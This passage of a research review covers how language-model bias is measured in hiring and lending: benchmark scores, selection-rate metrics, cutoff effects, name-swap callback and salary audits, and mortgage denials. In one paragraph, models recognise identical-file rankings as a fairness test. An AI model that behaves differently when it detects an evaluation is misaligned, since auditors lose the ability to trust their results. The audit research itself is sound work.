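| Writing a short comparison or essay | Partly explicit | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Completing a sentence | Implicit | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Filling in a blank | Implicit | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Choosing how a story continues | Implicit | 0.15 | 0.25 |
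| Assigning two people to roles | Implicit | 0.48 | 0.07 |

Scores vary so much within each model that a single benchmark could make Claude Haiku 4.5 look either very stereotyped or strongly opposed to stereotypes. The scores also don't fit the paper's summary, which says that models counter stereotypes on explicit tests and reproduce them on implicit ones. All seven models scored at least 0.91 on the most explicit task, choosing who gets a role, and four of the seven had a higher average score on the explicit tasks than on the implicit ones.

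The scores leave out refusals. GPT-5.4-mini declined to answer 22.9% of the decision questions and scored 1.00 because it chose the stereotyped option in every one it answered. A model that refused 99 of 100 questions and gave a stereotyped answer to the last would get the same score. Models that refuse different questions are also scored on different sets of questions, so their scores are hard to compare.

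The score that indicates neutrality also differs between tasks, although Kumar and colleagues use 0.5 for all of them. The story task offers a stereotyped, a neutral and an irrelevant continuation. A model that always chose the neutral one would score 0, which would count as extreme opposition to stereotypes on the paper's scale. In the plausibility task, the sentence about the marginalised group always came first, so a model that tended to choose the second sentence would score low regardless of what it associated with either group. This could partly explain Claude Haiku 4.5's score of 0.16.

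Some of the prompts are about what society believes. The instruction in the role task is to assign people "based on common societal perceptions", and in the blank-filling task it is to pick the most logical choice. If a model links the word "pure" with Brahmins in response, this may only show that it has learned the stereotype. That could still cause harm, but the score can't distinguish a model that has only learned a stereotype from one that also acts on it.

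Refusal rates are more informative. In the blank-filling task, the models refused 13.6% of questions that paired racial groups with negative descriptions, but only 3.4% of those with positive descriptions. For caste, the figures were 8.7% and 1.0%. This suggests that the models avoid insults more readily than flattering stereotypes about privileged groups.

Kumar and colleagues argue that safety training redirects bias without removing it. They tested only finished models, so they can't show what that training changed. They all work for Enkrypt AI, an AI security company with a commercial interest in finding that the models' built-in safeguards are inadequate. They describe their scoring rules and say their prompts and outputs are public, so other researchers can check the work.

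The answer format can affect a bias score as much as the question does. Yahia and colleagues also tried BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark, and found that the two smaller OLMo 2 models strongly favored particular answer letters, even after post-training. BBQ spreads the stereotyped answers about evenly over A, B and C, so a model that always answers "A", whatever the question, gets a bias score near zero.

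### Does debiasing have to happen in pretraining?

Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires changes during pretraining and can't rely on post-training. Some of their evidence supports this. Stereotypes appeared almost as soon as the models began to learn language, and ordinary post-training barely changed the overall scores. The choice of pretraining text changed the CrowS-Pairs score by up to 7.8 points.

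However, the post-training that Yahia and colleagues studied was meant to produce useful assistants, so its failure to remove stereotypes doesn't show that training designed to remove them would fail. For example, training Llama, Gemma and Phi on balanced loan questions brought their answers close to neutral without any change to pretraining. Yahia and colleagues didn't test a debiasing method at either stage. Their changes to the pretraining text had inconsistent effects, so a developer can't use their results to decide what to remove from it.

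The early appearance of stereotypes may make them harder to prevent. If a model learns to associate "nurse" with "she" the same way it learns to associate "nurse" with "hospital", filtering out a few offensive websites won't prevent the stereotype. The developer would have to change how often ordinary words occur together across all the training data, which might make the model worse at predicting text.

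The more important limitation is that these results measure the probabilities a model assigns to sentences, not the decisions it makes about people. Steed and colleagues found that an occupation classifier had almost the same gender gaps without pretraining, and recent hiring audits find that many post-trained models favour women. A developer who wants less stereotyped sentence probabilities has some reason to start with the pretraining text, but these results don't show that doing so would make an employer's shortlist fairer.

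## Tests of the decisions that models make

A model that screens applicants usually scores them, and somebody then turns the scores into decisions. An employer might interview everyone above a cutoff, or only the two highest scorers. A bias metric that compares the scores can miss a gap between groups that appears at this step.

### From scores to selections

In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) checked whether common bias metrics predict who gets selected. They tested ten open-weight models, from TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) to Llama 3 (70 billion), on two tasks. For résumé screening, the models judged how well candidates fitted four real job listings. Each pool had eight candidates, one for each combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups, and the researchers selected the top one or two. For essay grading,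 the models marked English essays by native speakers and by learners from ten countries.

The researchers simulated many rounds of selection and compared each group's selection rate with that of a reference group (White men for the résumés, native speakers for the essays). They then correlated these gaps with four metrics calculated from the scores. The average gap subtracts one group's mean score from another's. Earth mover's distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence measure how far apart two groups' score distributions are, without showing which group is ahead. The rank-biserial correlation is the replacement that Cyberey and colleagues propose. The correlations were:

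| Metric | Résumés, all candidates | Résumés, qualified candidates | Essays, all candidates | Essays, qualified candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

The average gap was useful for auditing essay scores but practically useless for résumés. Cyberey and colleagues suspect that the shape of the score distributions explains the difference. The essay scores were fairly symmetrical, while most résumé scores bunched near the top, with a few far below. Very low scores pull down a group's average but don't affect who ranks first.

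Suppose three candidates from group A score 95, 94 and 20, and three from group B score 93, 92 and 91. Group B's average is 22 points higher, yet an employer with two places will give both to group A. The rank-biserial correlation avoids this problem by pairing every candidate in A with every candidate in B:

rank-biserial correlation = share of pairs in which A's candidate scores higher − share in which B's does

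In the example, A's candidates win six of the nine pairs and lose three, so the result is +0.33, which correctly favours A. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and 0 is neutral.

The rank-biserial correlation also put the ten models in nearly the same fairness order as a ranking by their actual selection gaps, whereas the other metrics often rated more biased models as fairer. Some of this agreement is expected, because the correlation is calculated from the same ranking that decides who gets selected. An auditor who has that ranking and knows the number of places could calculate the selection rates directly.

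### How a cutoff can reverse a gap

No single number can describe a gap that changes direction with the cutoff. Suppose two groups' scores are normally distributed. Group A has a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 5, and group B has a mean of 68 and a standard deviation of 10. The share of each group that passes is:

| Cutoff | Group A | Group B | A minus B | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
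| 60 | 97.7% | 78.8% | +18.9 points | 0.81 |
| 70 | 50.0% | 42.1% | +7.9 points | 0.84 |
| 72 | 34.5% | 34.5% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 2.3% | 11.5% | −9.2 points | 0.20 |

Group A has the higher selection rate when the cutoff is below 72, and group B does when it is above 72, because B's scores are more spread out and more of them are very high. The employer narrowly passes the four-fifths rule with a cutoff of 60 but fails it badly with a cutoff of 80, which puts group A at a disadvantage.

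The average gap (2 points in A's favour) and the rank-biserial correlation are the same at every cutoff. The difference in score between a random candidate from A and one from B has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √(5² + 10²) = 11.2, so A's candidate scores higher 57% of the time and the correlation is +0.14. An employer who interviews only people scoring above 80 would conclude from both metrics that the model favours A, even though B's candidates are five times as likely to get an interview.

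Removing the gap in average scores wouldn't solve the problem. If a developer raised B's mean to 70 and left the spread alone, 15.9% of B would pass the cutoff of 80, and the gap in selection rates at that cutoff would widen from 9.2 to 13.6 percentage points. An audit therefore needs the selection rates at the cutoff the employer uses, and preferably at a few others in case the employer changes it.

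### Callbacks for identical résumés

Most audits of hiring decisions change only the name on a résumé, a test that economists developed for human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* adapts a field experiment in which 108 large US companies called back applicants with distinctively White names 1.6 percentage points more often than equally qualified applicants with distinctively Black names. The paper replaces the recruiters with fourteen language models. Each model considered 24,024 pairs of profiles for real job postings and answered only "yes" or "no".

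GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 points. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Two of those nine results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The gap also varied within model families. GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points, while GPT-5.4-mini had no significant gap. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B had none.

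The researchers suggest that changes in post-training reversed the bias. This is plausible, since post-training also makes models write about women more often, but the researchers tested only finished models. Their evidence of a break between generations also depends on GPT-3.5-turbo, the only 2023 model they tested.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* tested whether the preference for women extends to Japan, where about 11% of managers are women. The researchers converted 60 anonymised résumés from finance and healthcare into the standard Japanese format and presented each under twelve male and twelve female names. Five models scored the candidates from 1 to 10 for jobs such as finance manager, secretary, doctor and nurse.

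On average, a female name added 0.16 points. GPT-4o favored women most, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Llama 3.3 70B also favored women, but its result wasn't significant, so the abstract's statement that all five models showed a significant bias is too strong. Such a small difference matters only to candidates whose scores are close to the cutoff.

Telling the models to ignore names and gender made little difference overall, and Llama's preference for women became significant. Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the effect. But when software replaced the names with placeholders, GPT-4o refused to assess 42% of the résumés.

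In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found no clear bias in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They tested hiring, lending and medical triage with 40 names, asking for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings of four candidates. They fixed their main test before collecting any data, so they couldn't choose it to suit the results. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. The gap in shortlisting between Black and White names was −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +0.2).

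To check that their method could detect bias, the researchers added artificial gaps of known size to some rankings. The method measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. The hiring results are precise enough to rule out a ranking penalty as large as one found in an earlier study of charitable aid, but the lending and triage results are not. The audit used only twelve basic profiles in each field, so it provides little evidence about unusual applicants.

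### Higher ratings and lower pay

A model can favour women on one hiring question and men on another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested seven models on 120 real résumés under different names, asking how qualified each candidate was, whether to hire them and what to pay them. Overall, the models were 14% more likely to hire women than men with identical résumés, and they generally rated women as more qualified. But all the models except GPT-4 and Gemini offered women lower pay.

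The paper's most striking figures come from extreme cases. The model that was up to three times as likely to hire women was a 13-billion-parameter Llama, given one of the prompts meant to reduce bias. Mistral produced the widest pay gap, 89 cents for women per dollar for men, for consulting jobs, also with a prompt that asked for fairness. Its gap across all industries was under 3 cents. The work began as a 2024 master's thesis, so it tested models that few employers would choose now.

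The researchers measure bias by averaging 1 − p over comparisons between genders, where p is the p-value of a statistical test. A p-value depends on sample size as well as the size of the gap, so with enough résumés a trivial difference would score close to the maximum. The hiring rates and pay gaps are easier to interpret.

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, found the same pattern in pay and looked for its source. It used 2,484 anonymised résumés, with twelve versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In both roles, every model gave the male versions higher estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

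These versions differed in more than the name. The researchers had also described the men with words such as "decisive" and the women with words such as "empathetic", because people often write about candidates in this way. In a smaller experiment with 300 résumés, they therefore varied the two things separately. The table shows how much each raised the estimated salary, with asterisks marking effects that weren't statistically significant:

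| Model | Male name, title and pronouns: recruiter | Male-coded words: recruiter | Male name, title and pronouns: senior expert | Male-coded words: senior expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.4%* | +1.0% | −0.2%* | +1.5% |
| DeepSeek | +1.5% | +1.0% | +0.5%* | +1.5% |
| Llama | +1.3% | +2.3% | +2.0% | +1.7% |
| Mistral | +1.2% | +2.5% | +0.5%* | +2.9% |

The wording mattered in all eight cases, but the name in only four. A real applicant who describes herself as empathetic could therefore lose money even if the employer hides her name.

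The models also wrote short recommendations, which described the female versions as warmer and the male versions as more assertive. In these recommendations, the name itself had almost no effect. Most of the difference followed the words the researchers had put into the résumés, and some of it was the models repeating those words.

The results from Keita and colleagues are consistent with the audits of hiring decisions, because deciding whether to interview someone is a different task from estimating what that person would earn. A model might base a salary estimate partly on what it has learned about people's earnings, and men earn more on average. But if an employer used the estimate to make an offer, the model would help preserve the pay gap it had learned.

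### Inventing candidates and judging them

Some audits measure stereotypes and decisions in the same models, which makes the contrast between the two results more convincing. *GenderBench* (Pikuliak, 2025) tested twelve models on tasks ranging from character writing to hiring. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1, the models scored 0.57 to 0.84 for matching invented characters' genders to occupational stereotypes. No model scored above 0.10 on any of four measures of hiring decisions.

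The sizes of the scores aren't comparable across tests, but a model whose writing shows strong stereotypes can clearly still make nearly even hiring decisions. Other judgements were less even. When the models had to say who was right in a quarrel between a man and a woman, their scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.63, and they tended to side with the woman.

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found a similar contrast for caste in India. They asked four open-weight models to invent names for people in various occupations. Only 8% to 11% of the results had surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that the Indian constitution protects and that make up about 29% of the population. Gender was even more lopsided. Women made up less than 1% of the orthopaedic surgeons and 91% to almost 100% of the obstetrician-gynaecologists.

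The comparison for caste is rough, because a surname is an imperfect guide to caste and the professions don't have the same make-up as the population. Still, if an employer used these models to write training materials, the materials would include few candidates from the protected groups.

The researchers then had the models score résumés against job descriptions, changing only the names. They found no significant effect of caste on scores or shortlisting. In a parallel test with names from five racial and ethnic groups, three models again showed no significant differences, but Nemotron-3-Ultra showed significant differences in 29 comparisons between groups. It gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

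One likely reason for the contrast is that a model inventing a surgeon has only its associations to draw on when it chooses a name, whereas a model scoring a résumé already has the name and a job description with criteria to apply. An employer who leaves those criteria vague could make a biased decision more likely, but Roy and colleagues didn't test that.

### Real applicants without their names

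Name-swapping tests give each group the same résumés, which are often synthetic. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, instead used about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. They removed names and other personal details, had nine language models score each pairing, and counted a candidate as selected if the score reached that model's median. They divided the lowest selection rate among racial groups by the highest.

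The lowest group's selection rate divided by the highest group's was 0.774 for GPT-4o and 0.773 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, just under the four-fifths (0.8) threshold. Across the nine models, this ratio ranged from 0.640 to 0.809. GPT-4o selected 77% of Asian candidates, 69% of White candidates, 66% of Black candidates and 59% of Native American candidates. The confidence intervals for GPT-4o (0.70 to 0.85) and Gemini (0.73 to 0.81) both include 0.8, so either model might meet the threshold in a larger sample. Using the lowest rate among seven groups also tends to exaggerate the gap, because small groups have noisy rates.

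The four researchers work for Eightfold.ai, a company that sells hiring software. Their paper compares the language models with the company's own product, Match Score, using candidates from the company's data. Match Score was more accurate than the language models and had a better race ratio, at 0.957, but its gender ratio was 0.933, while GPT-4o's was 0.997. The company's involvement doesn't make these figures wrong, but an independent group should repeat the comparison before an employer relies on it.

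The models were given no names, so the gaps must come from the rest of the résumé, such as a university, a previous employer or a difference in relevant experience. An impact ratio can't separate these causes. Match Score predicted hiring success better and had much more equal selection rates, which is some evidence that experience doesn't explain the whole gap. But the accuracy comparison would be biased towards Match Score if recruiters had seen its scores when they chose whom to interview.

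The gap also depends on the cutoff. Because many candidates tied at the median, GPT-4o "selected" 68% of the pool. An employer who interviews the top 5% could find a much larger gap, or one that favours another group.

### Mortgage applications

Lending audits can test how models use the location of an applicant's prospective home, which lenders have often used against minorities. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, began with 8,373 mortgage applications that US lenders had denied, all from areas with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They showed four models two versions of each application. One version gave the area's real minority share and relative income, and the other gave the figures for a mostly White area in the same region with a similar income level. The applicant's own income, debts and loan were the same in both.

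Three of the four models denied the minority-area version significantly more often in most comparisons. The largest gap was in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of applications with a Hispanic area attached and 34.0% of the same applications with a White area attached. That 20.7-point gap is more than three times the largest gap in the yes-or-no callback audit, which was 5.8 points in favour of women.

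Mistral 7B made nearly the same decisions for both versions, but it gave more reasons for its denials when the area had a large minority population. The difference was significant in 12 of 15 combinations of state and group. Applicants use these reasons to decide what to fix before they reapply, so a longer list burdens them in a way that the denial rate doesn't measure. Instructions to avoid discrimination didn't reliably help and sometimes widened the gap. They also increased the disparity in how often the model gave the vague reason "Other".

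The sample contains only applications that lenders had already rejected, so the results may not hold for strong applicants. The models have only seven or eight billion parameters. The prompt also stated the minority share as a number, which a careful lender wouldn't do. Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gaps in lending, but they used names and much more capable models. Nobody has run the neighbourhood test on those models, so it is unclear whether the results differ because of the names or because of the models.

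### Equal averages and unstable decisions

A change of name can alter an individual's result even when no group has an advantage on average. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) studied a pipeline in which one model summarises a résumé and another judges the summary. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth that evaluated the candidate's fit for the job. The researchers produced eight versions of each summary, differing only in the race and gender the name suggested.

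They measured how often two versions of the same candidate would get different decisions. If k of the eight versions reach the cutoff, then

flip rate = k × (8 − k) ÷ 28

because eight versions form 28 pairs. If half of them pass, the rate is 16 ÷ 28, or 57%. With a cutoff of 6 out of 10, the average rates were:

| What the judge read | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| The résumé | 5.6% | 2.9% |
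| The evaluative sentence alone | 8.8% | 10.2% |
| The whole summary | 4.4% | 4.4% |

Some groups consistently scored higher when the judges read the résumés. GPT-4o-mini showed no significant difference between groups when it read only the evaluative sentence, but more decisions flipped, so an auditor who looked only at group averages would have approved the less stable system.

The finding is less alarming for whole summaries, which a real pipeline would probably pass on. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, they produced fewer flips than the résumés did. Randomness also accounts for much of the instability. In 72% to 88% of cases where changing the name caused a large shift in the evaluative sentence, rerunning the model with the same name also caused one.

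Roy and colleagues found similar instability in individual scores, even though their group averages were equal. GPT-OSS-120B gave one weakened engineering résumé 55 points under the name Pooja Nadar, whose surname is in the test's protected category, and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. But Nemotron gave a lawyer's résumé 78 points with a protected surname and 55 with one outside that category. The researchers picked these pairs after seeing the results, and with 80 names per résumé, some large differences are likely by chance. An applicant could still lose a job because of a random 23-point difference.

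Repeating identical requests is an easy way to detect this noise. Keita and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the same prompt twice for eight of the résumés in their study, and the two lists of recommended jobs differed as much as the lists for the male and female versions of a résumé. The male and female versions often received quite different lists, but this could reflect noise rather than bias.

### What changing a name can show

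If a model gives reliably different results to two applications that are identical except for the name, the name caused the difference. Few other tests of bias identify a cause so clearly. But this test measures the effect of only one signal in one prompt, and the overall effect on real applicants can be in the opposite direction.

Suppose a model adds 1 point for a woman's name and 10 points for an unbroken work history. In the applicant pool, 60% of women and 80% of men have an unbroken history, perhaps because more of the women took time off to raise children. In a name-swap test, which changes only the name on an application, the version with a woman's name always scores 1 point higher. But women average 1 + 6 = 7 points from these two factors, while men average 8. Whether the 10 points are fair depends on whether an unbroken history predicts good work, which a name swap doesn't test.

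Names are also an unreliable signal of race. Vohra and Ravikiran point out that names suggest social class as well, so an effect might come from either. A model may also fail to infer race from the information it is given. When Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group that each full profile was meant to represent, the models identified White candidates as White only 8% of the time, mostly because they answered that they couldn't tell. The absence of a gap could therefore mean that a model inferred race but didn't use it, or that it didn't infer race at all.

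Some traits hardly show in a name. *FairCoder* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) asked eleven models to write code to score job and college applicants. The code showed relatively little bias by gender or race, but more by age in hiring. In admissions, most models favoured applicants whose parents were rich or had doctorates.

Models can also recognise a fairness test. Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four candidates whose files were identical except for the names, and the models declared a tie every time. When asked afterwards about the purpose of the request, they described a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. This doesn't prove that they were hiding a preference, because they also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and a tie is the right answer when the files are the same. Still, comparing identical files, the most obvious test, reveals nothing about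 preferences. The models mentioned fairness testing only 2% of the time when the candidates also differed in quality, so Vohra and Ravikiran relied on those rankings.

The order in which candidates are listed can matter as much as their names. In the same study, being first on the list improved a candidate's rank by 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 0.05 for the largest effect of race or gender, although the difference between the two effects wasn't statistically reliable. But Roy and colleagues found that strong candidates did best when they came last. With two of their models, the weaker of two résumés usually won if it came second. Researchers who always list one group first could mistake an order effect for discrimination, so they need to rotate the order.

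### Systems in use

There is little evidence from systems that employers and lenders actually use. Nearly all of these audits query a model directly, whereas a company's system may add its own instructions, filters and scoring rules, and a recruiter may overrule it. Anzenberg and colleagues used real applicants, but the language models scored them retrospectively, so the scores did not affect any decisions.

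Keita and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context. The models then favoured Black and female candidates, with interview rates up to 12 percentage points higher, about twice the largest gap in the yes-or-no callback audit.

Human review doesn't necessarily correct a model's bias. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment on résumé screening in which a language model's biased recommendations changed reviewers' decisions. A reviewer could also counteract the bias, or only look at candidates the model had already approved. To measure the combined effect of the model and the reviewers, researchers would need an employer's records of the model's scores, the cutoffs, the recruiters' changes and the final offers, broken down by group.

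The impact ratios that New York City requires employers to publish come from real use, but a ratio alone doesn't show what the software contributed. A low ratio could also result from the mix of applicants or the way the employer advertised the job.

Lawsuits may bring out better records. According to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling doesn't decide whether the claims are true.
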